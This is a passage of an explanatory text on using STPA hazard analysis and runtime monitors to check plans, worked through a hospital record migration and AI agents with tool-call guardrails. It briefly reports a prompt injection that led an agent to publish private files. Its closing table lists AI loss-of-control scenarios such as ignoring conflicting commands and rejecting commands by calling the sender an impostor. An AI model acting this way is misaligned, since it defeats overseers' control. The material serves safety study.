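- **Reconciliation:** complete, incomplete or unknown. "Complete" means that every record matched, "incomplete" that some were missing or different, and "unknown" that the comparison has produced no result.
- **Old system writable:** yes or no.
- **Backup verified:** yes or no. "Yes" means that somebody has restored the new system's backup and found it intact.
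- **Paper fallback ready:** yes or no. "Yes" means that every ward has up-to-date printed charts and can record new prescriptions on them.

"Unknown" is included because a variable's values have to cover every possibility. Thomas points out that it is easy to list only "open" and "closed" for a door and forget that it can be partly open. "Unknown" also meets the rule that a context must describe an actual state, because whether the comparison has produced a result is a fact about the migration and does not depend on the software's process model.

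The four variables give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 contexts. The reviewer considers each one with the command given and with it withheld, so she has 48 rows to judge. She can do this using a few facts about the hospital:

- If records are missing or different in the new system, clinicians who use it will rely on bad records. If the comparison has no result, she assumes the worst.
- If the old system is still writable, someone may go on entering prescriptions there after the switch.
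- If nobody has verified the new system's backup, the new system may hold the only intact copy of any prescription entered after the switch. Clinicians could then overwrite it, which is H-3.
- The terminals lose their connection for a few minutes during the switch, so the wards need paper charts to work from.
- If the old system is locked, clinicians need either paper charts or the new system to record changes.

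Many of the 48 rows have the same answer for the same reason, so the reviewer can merge them. Thomas merges the rows of a table for the train doors this way, reducing 16 contexts to six rows.

| Context | Number of contexts | Command given | Command withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system writable | 12 | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Old system locked, paper fallback not ready | 6 | Hazardous | Hazardous |
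| Old system locked, paper fallback ready, but reconciliation not complete or backup not verified | 5 | Hazardous | Not hazardous for a limited time |
| Old system locked, paper fallback ready, reconciliation complete and backup verified | 1 | Not hazardous | Not hazardous for a limited time |

Giving the command is hazardous in 23 of the 24 contexts, and withholding it is hazardous in six, so 29 of the 48 rows are hazardous. The reviewer isn't allowed to rely on safeguards, but the paper charts still count here because the table includes their actual state in the context instead of assuming they are ready. Thomas treated the nuclear plant's other cooling systems the same way.

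### Why the table stays small

Twelve steps can go in 12! = 479,001,600 orders. Most would make no sense, such as switching the terminals before copying any records, but even the sensible ones are too many for anyone to read through. The table is much smaller because it ignores how the plan reached a given state. Thousands of orders might lead to a state where the old system is locked and the wards have no charts, and the same row applies to all of them.

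The 479 million orders are arrangements of the whole plan, while the 48 rows cover a single command, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each of the twelve steps needed a table of the same size, the reviewer would have 576 rows. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the size of a table, so a table with ten of them would have 1,024 contexts and 2,048 rows for one command.

Thomas offers several ways to keep the work manageable. An analyst can use one "emergency" variable for fire, smoke and toxic gas, because all three require an evacuation. She can reduce a train's speed to "moving" or "stopped". She can also write a few general rules, such as "closing the valve is hazardous whenever other cooling is inadequate", and have software apply them to every row. Thomas reports using such rules to fill in tables with hundreds of rows. Software can also generate the combinations, and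 engineers then cross out the harmless ones. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* lists applications of the formal method to a radiation therapy machine, adaptive cruise control and an unmanned cargo spacecraft.

Ignoring the order of events is safe only if the variables capture everything about the past that still matters. Suppose someone verifies the backup at noon, and at one o'clock the software converts every date in the new system to another format. "Backup verified" is still true, but the backup no longer matches the hospital's records. To fix this, the staff would have to define the variable as "backup verified since the last change to the format".

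### From rows to constraints

An analyst can turn each hazardous row into a constraint on the controller. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, gives a template for each of the four types:

- Controller X shall provide command Y when D.
- Controller X shall not provide command Y when E.
- Controller X shall provide command Y within F seconds of G.
- Controller X shall stop providing command Y within H seconds of J.

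He uses the same templates to write procedures for human operators, so the hospital could also use them to write instructions for its staff. Four constraints of the "shall not provide" form cover all 23 contexts in which the switch-over is hazardous:

- The executing software shall not switch the terminals when reconciliation is incomplete or unknown. [H-1]
- The executing software shall not switch the terminals when the old system is writable. [H-1]
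- The executing software shall not switch the terminals when nobody has verified the new system's backup. [H-3]
- The executing software shall not switch the terminals when the paper fallback is not ready. [H-1]

The six contexts in which withholding the command is also hazardous are harder to deal with. Thomas expresses the problem in logic. Let HP(H, c) mean that providing the command in context c leads to hazard H, let HNP(H, c) mean that not providing it leads to hazard H, and let R(c) mean that the controller is required to provide it. A safe set of requirements must satisfy two conditions for every hazard and every context:

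HP(H, c) ⇒ not R(c)

HNP(H, c) ⇒ R(c)

If providing a command and withholding it both lead to hazards in the same context, whether the same hazard or different ones, R(c) would have to be both true and false. No rule about that command can keep the system safe there. Software can find these conflicts, but an engineer usually has to resolve them by changing the design.

All six of the hospital's conflicts arise when the old system is locked and the paper charts aren't ready. The hospital can avoid them with a constraint on an earlier command: the executing software shall not lock the old system when the paper fallback is not ready. Charts that were ready on Friday can still run out on Sunday, so the plan also needs a way to unlock the old system. A timing constraint can make sure the software uses it: the executing software shall switch the terminals or unlock the old system within F hours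 of locking it. The hospital would set F based on how long its wards can work safely on paper.

In the one context where switching is safe, waiting is also safe for a while, so the "shall not" constraints alone would allow the software to do nothing. Thomas therefore adds requirements based on the system's purpose. For example, a train's doors must open when the train has stopped at a platform, even if leaving them shut would hurt nobody. The hospital could require the software to switch the terminals once all four conditions hold.

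### Omissions and harmful combinations

People usually review a plan by reading the steps on the page, which makes a missing step hard to notice. The hospital's plan might correctly lock the old system, run the reconciliation and switch the terminals, but have no command to unlock the old system if the reconciliation fails. The wards would then have to keep working on paper until somebody worked out what to do. Considering each command as "not given" makes the reviewer look for such gaps, because she works from the commands available in the control structure as well as those in the plan. "Unlock the old system" wasn't in the first version of that structure. She recognised the need for it from the conflict in the table, and can now add it and analyse it like any other command.

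Tables also reveal steps that are harmful only in combination. Suppose the software locks the old system at step 6, the wards print their charts at step 8, and the software switches the terminals at step 9. Between steps 6 and 8 the wards have nowhere to record a prescription, which puts the hospital in one of the six conflicting contexts. This happens even though locking the system and printing the charts are both precautions, and the lock sensibly stops doctors from entering prescriptions that the copy would miss. Printing the charts before locking the system removes the problem.

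A careful reader might spot this in a twelve-step plan, but she would be less likely to in a sixty-step plan, where the two steps might be forty apart and concern different departments. With the table, she only has to track the four variables as she reads and look up the matching row whenever one changes.

### Variables that nobody included

The contexts include only the variables the analyst thought of. Thomas acknowledges that his method "relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values". He argues that any method of hazard analysis depends on this ability, and that listing the variables at least makes it easier to see what is missing.

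The hospital's table has such a gap, because none of its four variables covers who can read the new system. If the software switched the terminals before setting the permissions, the plan could still fall in the table's single safe context even though any employee could open any patient's record. The list of unsafe control actions included this case as a switch-over out of order, but the table has no row for it.

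Tracing the variables back to the hazards would have exposed the mistake. Thomas starts with each hazard and asks what determines whether it occurs, then breaks the answer down further. In his example of a machine that treats tumours with proton beams, the hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. Where the beam lands depends partly on the patient's position, which depends on the position of the table and of the patient on it. A reviewer who did this for the hospital would find that H-2 had no variable. Adding "permissions set" (yes or no) would give her 48 contexts and 96 rows, and the switch-over would be safe only if the permissions were also set.

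This check can't reveal a variable that depends on something missing from the control structure. Suppose the pharmacy has an automatic dispensing cabinet that reads prescriptions directly from the old system. It isn't a ward terminal, so after the switch-over it still reads the old records, which no longer change. On Monday it releases drugs that a doctor stopped on Sunday. H-1 and SC-1 both cover this outcome, but the reviewer has no variable for the cabinet because nobody told her it existed. She could fill in all 96 rows correctly and still approve the plan. To find the cabinet, she would need to ask the pharmacy or have someone list every device that connects to the old system.

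## Turning constraints into checks on a plan

One of the hospital's constraints is that the executing software shall not switch the ward terminals when reconciliation is incomplete or unknown. The reviewer can apply this if somebody tells her the result of the comparison. A program applying it at 3 a.m. on Sunday needs something it can read, such as a log entry reporting that every record matched. But the log can contain that entry even when the records don't match, and a program that reads only the log can't detect the error.

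### Specifications, assumptions and requirements

Requirements engineers work out what a piece of software has to achieve before anyone writes it. Their standard account of this gap comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which is the computer and its software, from the environment, which is the part of the world that the software should affect. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, takes its definitions from their paper. Three of them, in simpler words, are:

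- **Requirement (R):** a condition that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- **Domain assumption (K):** a fact about the environment that holds without the machine or in spite of it.
- **Specification (S):** a condition that programmers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

The specification is good enough if the requirement follows logically from it and the assumptions:

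S, K ⊢ R

Zave writes that the framework lets us determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. A reviewer can apply the same standard to a check on a plan. The safety constraint is R and the check is S, and the reviewer isn't finished until she has a list K that, together with S, is enough to establish R.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift to show why S isn't enough by itself. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where someone pressed a button. The software can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so it depends on facts about the lift to get the car to the right place. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that stops the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch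 below the floor. If wear let the car coast for 12 inches, the same software would still meet its specification, but passengers would face a step of almost four inches.

Jackson says the requirement R must follow from the specification and the assumptions "with no further knowledge of the environment". If the hospital's reviewer thinks "of course nobody would do that" while checking this, her list is missing an assumption.

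He also restricts what a specification can mention. It has to reduce to rules that, when a condition c holds, require the machine either to bring about an event e before a deadline or to prevent e. The machine must control e, and it must be able to work out c from past events in which it took part. Thomas's templates for constraints on a controller have almost the same form but don't limit the condition in this way. Software can evaluate a condition such as "the comparison program has reported a match", but not "a nurse is reading last week's printout".

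Some requirements therefore can't be met by a program by itself. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift can't identify who pressed which button, so somebody would have to change the lift. If the hospital wants to be sure nobody uses last week's printouts, somebody has to go round the wards and collect them.

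A requirement can also be ambiguous even when its words seem clear. Jackson gives the example of "flight" in an airline's software, where it is unclear whether a cancelled flight still counts. Before a comparison program could report that every record matched, the hospital would have to decide whether "every record" includes patients who went home last year and prescriptions that a doctor has stopped.

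### The assumptions behind one check

Take SC-1, the constraint that the medication records clinicians rely on must be complete, correct and up to date. For the moment just after the switch-over, the reviewer proposes this check as S: the executing software switches the terminals only if the comparison program, run after the old system's locking, has reported that every record matches. To get from there to SC-1 she needs at least seven assumptions:

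1. When the software locked the old system, the records in it were complete and correct.
2. After the lock, the old system accepts no changes from any terminal, program or device.
3. The comparison program reports a match only if both copies give the same patient, drug, dose, unit and schedule.
4. Between the comparison and the switch, nothing changes the new records except the staff's additions from the paper charts.
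5. Staff enter every prescription written on paper into the new system, correctly, before anyone relies on it for that patient.
6. After the switch, every terminal displays what the new system holds.
7. After the switch, clinicians and the devices they use take medication information only from the terminals.

With these assumptions, the conclusion follows. The reported match and the third and fourth assumptions imply that the new records are the same as the old ones, apart from the additions. The first two assumptions imply that the old records were complete and correct as of the lock, and the fifth implies that they have since been brought up to date. The last two assumptions connect the database to what a nurse reads before giving a dose.

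The argument fails if any one of the seven is removed. A program that compared the numbers but ignored the units would report a match even if the conversion had turned micrograms into milligrams. If the old system already held a wrong dose, a faultless migration would copy it, and SC-1 would be false on Monday. The hospital might respond by negotiating a weaker requirement, for example that the new records be no worse than the old, but it can't negotiate whether the old records are correct.

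A false assumption is hard to notice because the software works as specified. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car whose handbrake is meant to release itself when the driver wants to set off. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when a sensor shows the motor speeding up. This relies on the motor speeding up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning speeds it up as well, and the brake comes off while the driver is sitting still. The paper also mentions an incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The cause may have been an unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres slide on a film of water.

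His remedy is to negate each doubtful assumption and look for conditions that would make the negation true. The engineer repeats this until she reaches causes specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. For the hospital's seventh assumption, the reviewer would start from "something takes medication information from a source other than the terminals" and ask what that could be. One answer is the pharmacy's dispensing cabinet, which the context table missed. The written assumption gives the reviewer a specific question for the pharmacist, but it only helps if she thinks to mention devices when she writes it and the pharmacist remembers the cabinet.

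Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions about what people will do, which he calls expectations, from assumptions about how things are. The fifth assumption is an expectation, and an organisation can support it with a written procedure and someone to make sure that staff follow it. Van Lamsweerde also requires the statements in the argument to be consistent with one another. This matters because anything follows from a contradiction. If the reviewer listed both that the old system accepts no changes after the lock and that doctors can always record a prescription in it, she could "prove" that any plan satisfies SC-1.

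She can turn some assumptions into further checks. To check the fourth, the software could refuse to switch if the new system's log shows any change since the comparison other than the staff's additions. But that check works only if the log records every change. Each new check reduces what the hospital has to assume but doesn't eliminate it.

### A calendar agent with formal rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to use STPA to derive rules that a program can enforce on an AI agent. The short paper appeared in the "new ideas and emerging results" track of ICSE, a software engineering conference. Its agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message.

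In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then writes to colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works properly. The harm comes from passing the output of one tool to another.

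A developer could have another AI model read outgoing emails and block any that look sensitive. Doshi and colleagues object that the developer would have to anticipate the problem, and that the model could still miss a sensitive appointment or block a harmless message. They want a rule that makes such disclosures impossible.

Doshi and colleagues begin with an adapted form of STPA. Like Leveson and Thomas, they define losses in terms of what stakeholders value, and they count people with an indirect stake in the agent as well as its user. The user values privacy, so one loss is leaking private information. The other people at a meeting value timely news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change. Doshi and colleagues then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses are important enough to address. This covers roughly STPA's first step and part of its third.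 It doesn't include a control structure or check each command for the four ways it can be unsafe.

Two requirements come out of the analysis, and each becomes a specification:

| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. | SPEC1: All details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. Each `send_email` call must exclude data private to the recipient. Users may confirm privacy labels. |
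| REQ2: When the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees. | SPEC2: Each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one `send_email` to every attendee. |

SPEC1 is an information-flow rule, meaning that it restricts where data may go. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so nothing from that event may reach him. A program can enforce this by checking where the data came from, without having to recognise that the name of a disease is sensitive. SPEC2 is a temporal rule, which restricts the order of events.

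Each specification implies its requirement only under certain assumptions. SPEC1 protects the user only if the list of attendees is right and each email address belongs to the person it names. SPEC2 refers to the call to `update_event`, not its result, so if the call fails, an agent that obeys SPEC2 will tell everyone about a new time that isn't in the calendar. A reviewer following STPA's third step would find this problem by asking what happens when the agent sends an email after a failed update.

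Doshi and colleagues sort sequences of tool calls and data flows into four enforcement tiers. A blocklist holds those that a program must always refuse, such as private data going into `send_email`. A mustlist holds those that have to happen, such as an email to each attendee after an update. An allowlist lets safe ones proceed without asking the user, such as the first notification to each attendee. The last tier, confirmation, asks the user about doubtful or high-stakes cases, such as including private information in an email. People who have to approve every action soon approve without reading, so Doshi and colleagues want to ask the user only when a decision could lead to a real loss.

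Developers can choose how cautious to be within these tiers. The strictest option is to block `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. A looser one hides unrelated events from the agent while it composes the message. A developer who accepts some risk could allow emails that follow an approved template, or ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

A program can apply such rules only if it can identify which data are private and which tools send data out. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that includes only a few optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues would require each tool's provider to supply labels stating what the tool can do (read, write, execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its outputs are verified. A program could then stop anything marked private from reaching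 a tool marked as writing to the outside, and ask the user when a label reads "unsure".

To test the idea, they modelled the labelled tools in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. They defined each hazardous flow as a condition on the model's state. For example, `private_leak` is true if private data reach an unauthorised tool. The Alloy Analyzer then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed size for one that made such a condition true. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data in an email. With the rules, it found none, but it still found useful sequences in which the agent created an event, rescheduled it and emailed the participants.

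This is good evidence that, in the model and up to the size the analyser searched, the rules are consistent and block the leak without also blocking the agent's job. Doshi and colleagues haven't yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls, which they list as their next step. They report no figures for how often a real agent would fail at its task or interrupt the user. The guarantee also depends on the labels. They think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but they would want approved vendors or some form of certification for anyone else's. They limit the approach to agents with one narrow job, because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely.

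*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a more ambitious family of approaches with the same structure. These approaches have three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the safety specification is R, despite its name, and the world model supplies K. In the calendar example, the Alloy model of the tools is a very small world model, and the analyser is a verifier that searches up to a limit instead of proving a theorem.

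STPA could help write the safety specification, since it derives constraints from losses that people have agreed on. It would contribute less to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want that model to be mathematical and precise enough to support quantitative guarantees, whereas an STPA analyst describes the process in words and assumes the worst environment. Such a model is feasible for three calendar tools, but nobody has one for a hospital. A proof based on a hospital model that left out the dispensing cabinet would be valid but wouldn't protect the patients.

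### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a program that follows another program's actions and steps in before a forbidden one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe each step and halt the other program. The monitor has no information about what that program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

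Write p(σ) for "run σ is acceptable", where a run is a sequence of steps. Schneider shows that an enforceable rule must satisfy three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run separately. A system obeys the rule if p(σ) is true for every run σ.
- Nothing that happens later can redeem a bad beginning. If p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every bad run goes wrong at some definite point. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

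Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, and summarise it as "nothing bad happens". The term is narrower than STPA's "safety constraint", and some of the hospital's safety constraints aren't safety properties.

A monitor can enforce the rule against switching the terminals before a match by tracking only whether its state is "matched" or "not matched". It starts in "not matched", moves to "matched" when the comparison program reports that every record agrees, and goes back if the software changes the format of the records. If the software tries to switch the terminals while the state is "not matched", the monitor halts it. Schneider draws a two-state monitor of this kind for the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. Doshi and colleagues' strictest option, no `send_email` after `list_events`, is the same rule with different names.

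"The wards will eventually get a working record system back" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because it requires that something good eventually happens. The monitor can never detect a violation of this rule, since however long the wards have waited, the software might still unlock the old system in the next minute.

The hospital tried to avoid the problem by requiring the software to switch the terminals or unlock the old system within F hours of locking it. This is a safety property, because after F hours the violation is definite, but a monitor that can only halt the software can't enforce it. Schneider explains why with a similar rule, that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Stopping the program would be enough if the limit were a number of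 the program's own steps. Halting the hospital's software just before the deadline would leave the old system locked and the wards running out of paper, much as the chemical reactor in England overheated after its computer froze the controls.

The monitor itself must therefore be able to unlock the old system. Monitors that can insert commands as well as block them can enforce more rules than Schneider's can, including some that aren't safety properties. But such a monitor is a controller in STPA's sense, so the staff would have to analyse its commands too.

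SPEC2 has the same problem. Schneider discusses a rule that a seller who has taken a payment must do nothing else before providing the service. A monitor can block everything else, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop. Likewise, a monitor for SPEC2 can block every other tool call after an update until the agent has written to each attendee. If the agent stops, nobody hears about the new time. The mustlist needs something that can send the emails when the agent doesn't.

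An agent can also easily satisfy a safety property by doing less. Schneider points out that ruling out more runs never violates such a property, and in the extreme a monitor could forbid everything. A count of violations is therefore not very informative without a count of the tasks the agent finished.

### Why information flow is harder

SPEC1 belongs to a class of rules that don't meet even the first of Schneider's conditions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. An observer who sees a 1 can't conclude that the secret is 1, because either output is possible whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret. Every run of this program is also a possible run of the first, so nobody can find the leak by examining runs one at a time. They have to compare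 runs with different secrets.

Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. One of the best-known examples is noninterference, which requires that deleting the actions of people with access to secrets would not change what everyone else observes. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics for stating such rules and algorithms for checking them, including at run time.

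The calendar agent violates noninterference even when it works correctly. Without the medical appointment, there would be no clash and Bob would get no email. The email lets him infer that something came up, and the new meeting time depends on an event he isn't allowed to know about. A strict reading of SPEC1, under which anything derived from private data stays private, would block the email the agent is meant to send. The user therefore has to release some information deliberately, and the Alloy model includes steps in which the user confirms a disclosure or declassifies data.

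In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless behaviour. Blocking all email after the agent has read the calendar is a safety property. It stops this agent from emailing anything it read there, but also from telling Bob that the meeting has moved. SC-2 is easier for the hospital to enforce because it covers who can read the records, not what an outsider could infer. Controlling access is a safety property, and the monitor can refuse each forbidden request as it arrives.

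### Checking before and during execution

A reviewer can have a program check the plan before anything runs, check each command just before the software carries it out, or do both. Three of the hospital's constraints show how the two checks differ.

| Constraint on the executing software | Check on the plan | Check during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Don't lock the old system when the paper fallback is not ready. | Every path through the plan prints the charts before the lock. | Block the lock until each ward has confirmed its charts. |
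| Don't switch the terminals when reconciliation is incomplete or unknown. | The switch comes after the comparison and depends on its result. | Block the switch unless the comparison has reported a match. |
| Switch the terminals or unlock the old system within F hours of locking it. | Every path from the lock leads to a switch or an unlock, even if a step fails. | Start a timer at the lock and unlock the old system before F hours have passed. |

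The check on the plan covers steps that haven't happened yet, so it can catch a missing unlock command on Friday. A monitor would detect the problem only on Sunday morning, with the wards already on paper. Rejecting a plan is also much safer than halting one, because a migration that stops halfway may leave the hospital worse off than before it began.

Schneider's class of monitors excludes programs that analyse all of a system's possible runs in advance, and he leaves open how much more such programs can enforce. He notes that if the analysis proves a program can't break a rule, nobody needs a monitor for that rule. In one technique, proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program includes a proof that a machine can check before the program runs. This suits a reviewer who can't follow the planner's reasoning. The planner could find a proof that its plan satisfies the constraints, and a simple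 program that the hospital trusts could check each line. The reviewer would still have to examine the assumptions the proof starts from.

Those assumptions include facts nobody knows on Friday, such as whether the records will match. A check on the plan can confirm that the switch depends on the comparison, but only a check during execution can use the result. Even then, in the rule language described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a rule can refer to the outputs of earlier tool calls but not to those of the current or future calls. So a rule in that language couldn't forbid the hospital's software from running a conversion that will damage the records. It could require a successful trial on a copy first, but the hospital would then be assuming that the real conversion behaves like the trial.

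*Soteria* (2026) combines the two kinds of check for agents built on language models. It formally verifies the agent's plan, then monitors its tool calls. Its developers tested it on τ²-Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests and must follow the airline's policies. In five runs that allowed three retries when a plan failed, the system never broke the formal rules. Its score for useful work, which counts only if the agent keeps to the rules, averaged 50.8 per cent. In the main experiments, which allowed eight retries, it completed 60 per cent of the tasks.

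The gap between the two scores suggests that the planner often needs several attempts to produce an acceptable plan. A hospital using such a system should expect many plans to be sent back for revision, and perhaps no plan for some jobs. On useful work, *Soteria* clearly outscored both an agent with no guardrail and one using NeMo, Nvidia's guardrail toolkit. Its range of uncertainty overlapped with that of AgentSpec, another system that enforces rules at run time, so these runs don't establish which of the two is more useful.

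The monitor's checks take negligible time compared with the language model's, because it evaluates each rule on the actual sequence of calls and skips the heavier logical solving. Blocking a bad call early can even save time, because the agent doesn't have to recover from the mistake, and the saving grows with the length of the task. The result is encouraging for airline bookings, where someone has already written the policies down. However, "no violations" means only that the agent never broke the formal rules. Whether those rules captured everything the airline cared about depends again on S, K and R.

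### Keeping enforcement outside the planner

Writing a constraint only into the planner's instructions is the easiest way to apply it, but it gives the reviewer little assurance, however clearly she words it. A planner that has misunderstood the state of the records will apply the rule to its mistaken picture of them. A planner may also fail to follow its instructions. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which instructions that somebody had slipped into an agent's input led it to read private files and publish their contents. They argue that something independent of the agent should intercept every tool call and evaluate it before it runs.

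According to Schneider, a monitor is reliable only if it receives every relevant action and the program it controls cannot alter it. At the hospital, the planner should have no password for the database, so that it can act only through the executing software, where the monitor runs. Neither the planner nor the executing software should be able to change the files that hold the monitor's rules and its record of the current state.

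Meeting the requirement to receive every action takes more knowledge than it seems to. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. The hospital's software can switch the terminals with the "switch" command, but it could also give the new server the old server's network address, and the terminals would connect to the new system without that command. A planner might choose this because it is quicker. The reviewer needs someone who knows the network to list the ways a terminal can end up on the new system.

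Writing the rules is also slow, and one way to save time is to have the agent write them. Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, had a coding agent look for dangerous ways to combine its own tools, run tests to confirm them, and write rules to prevent them. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the rules were for SELinux, a Linux security mechanism that allows or denies access according to labels on files. The agent was fairly good at finding the dangerous combinations, but most of its rules couldn't be applied. For example, it would write a rule about files labelled `sensitive_t` when no such label existed, and even after prompting it failed to create the label and attach it to the right files. Very few of the rules passed the whole process.

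GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may well get the commands right. The experiment still illustrates how a rule can look correct but protect nothing because its terms aren't linked to the actual files. Chen and Cong also assumed that the agent was not compromised and would reveal dangerous combinations instead of hiding them. That is reasonable for an early prototype, but a reviewer who is unsure whether to trust the planner can't rely on it.

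*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The controllers in the analysis include the model, the programs that validate its output, the gate that releases results, and the engineer on call. The analysis produced 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for the surrounding machinery, and the developers tied each one to the specific point in the code that enforces it.

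The hospital could likewise write next to each constraint and assumption where it is enforced. The reconciliation rule belongs at the command that switches the terminals, and SC-2 belongs where the database grants access. The software can't enforce the assumption that staff will copy every paper prescription into the new system, so next to that one the hospital would have to write the name of a person on each ward.

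## How plan review fails when the constraints are right

Suppose the hospital's constraints and its table of when a switch-over would be hazardous are both correct, but on Friday afternoon the reviewer still approves a plan that locks the old record system before the wards have printed their charts. In STPA's fourth step, analysts work out how this could happen. They call each explanation a loss scenario.

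### Tracing causes around the control loop

For this step, Leveson and Thomas suggest extending the control structure with sensors, which produce the feedback, and actuators, which carry out the commands.

If an airliner's autobrake doesn't brake after landing, the braking computer may have lost power, its rules may be faulty, or another controller may have sent it a bad command. The computer's process model may also be wrong. For example, the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working, which could lead the computer to register the aircraft as stopped.

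Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to identify why the computer received no touchdown signal, because engineers can't prevent missing feedback without knowing the cause. The wheels might be sliding on a wet runway, a filter might be delaying the signal, or a crosswind landing might have produced conflicting indications.

Equipment can also fail to follow correct commands. A wiring error may keep the computer's braking command from reaching the brakes, or a faulty valve may apply the brakes during take-off when no controller commanded it.

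In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) sorts loss scenarios into four classes by where the control loop goes wrong: the controller's behaviour, its feedback, the delivery of its command, or the process itself. The analyst writes one broad scenario for each class and looks for a solution, adding detail only where she doesn't find one.

Thomas applies this to the Mars Polar Lander, where no part had failed. The analyst asks what input would make a working touchdown sensor report a landing in mid-air. A strong enough vibration would, so she has a precise question for the engineer who designed the legs.

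### The reviewer as a controller

The reviewer is also a controller. Her commands are to approve, reject or return a plan, and her most dangerous mistake is to approve a hazardous one. Friday's mistake, written as an unsafe control action, is "the reviewer approves the plan when it locks the old system before the wards have paper charts" [H-1]. Thomas's four classes describe four ways that plan could go ahead.

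| Where the loop goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's decision | The plan clearly shows the lock at step 6 and the charts at step 8, and she approves it anyway. |
| Her information | She receives a summary that lists both steps under "preparation" without giving their order. |
| The delivery of her command | She rejects the plan at 5:55 p.m. The message arrives after 6 p.m., when the executing software treats silence as approval. |
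| The process | She rejects the plan and the software runs none of it, but the old system locks itself at midnight for scheduled maintenance. |

Training the reviewer to read plans more carefully would help only with the case in the first row. The cases in the last two rows lead to the same hazard even though she made the right decision.

A reviewer who knows the rules can still approve a bad plan because her process model is wrong. She may remember that every ward printed charts for last month's power test and believe those charts are still current. She may also have a wrong model of the planner, for instance by assuming it can handle this migration because it handled ten small ones well.

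A wrong process model often comes from poor feedback. Suppose the reviewer's screen shows each ward as "ready" unless its staff report a problem. A ward whose staff never read the message will appear ready. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback doesn't arrive. Feedback can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as when the number of records matches but the doses don't. Or it can arrive too late, after the step it describes.

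Her decision rule may also be flawed. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw is to assume that an earlier command worked, especially when no feedback confirms it. For example, the reviewer might spot the missing charts, return the plan with a note, and then approve the planner's second version on the assumption that it contains the correction. A written procedure can also have gaps. In one of the handbook's scenarios, pilots see a fault light for the braking computer but leave the computer on because their procedures don't include switching it off. The hospital's procedure might similarly omit what to do when the comparison of old and new records returns no result.

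The reviewer may also know that the plan is hazardous but lack the authority to stop it. If only the head of IT can postpone a migration, and he is on a flight, her rejection is just advice. Or she may have formal authority but feel unable to use it because the old system's licence expires on Monday and a delay would be expensive.

### What an AI planner adds

These causes would also apply to a plan from a human contractor. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) looked for causes that become more likely, or take a new form, when the controlled process includes an AI. They matched each part of the control loop with characteristics of AI that could make that part fail.

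| Part of the loop | Characteristics of AI | One resulting scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision rule | It is faster and more knowledgeable than its controllers, and valuable to them. | People see that they should take the system offline but depend on it too much to do so. |
| The controller's process model | Its goals and capabilities are hard to know, and updates change them. | People design safeguards for a weaker system than the one they have. |
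| The controlled process | It can act on its own and pursue goals. | The AI ignores commands that conflict with one of its goals. |
| Sensors and actuators | Its workings are hard to inspect. | The AI rejects a command by claiming that the sender is an impostor. |

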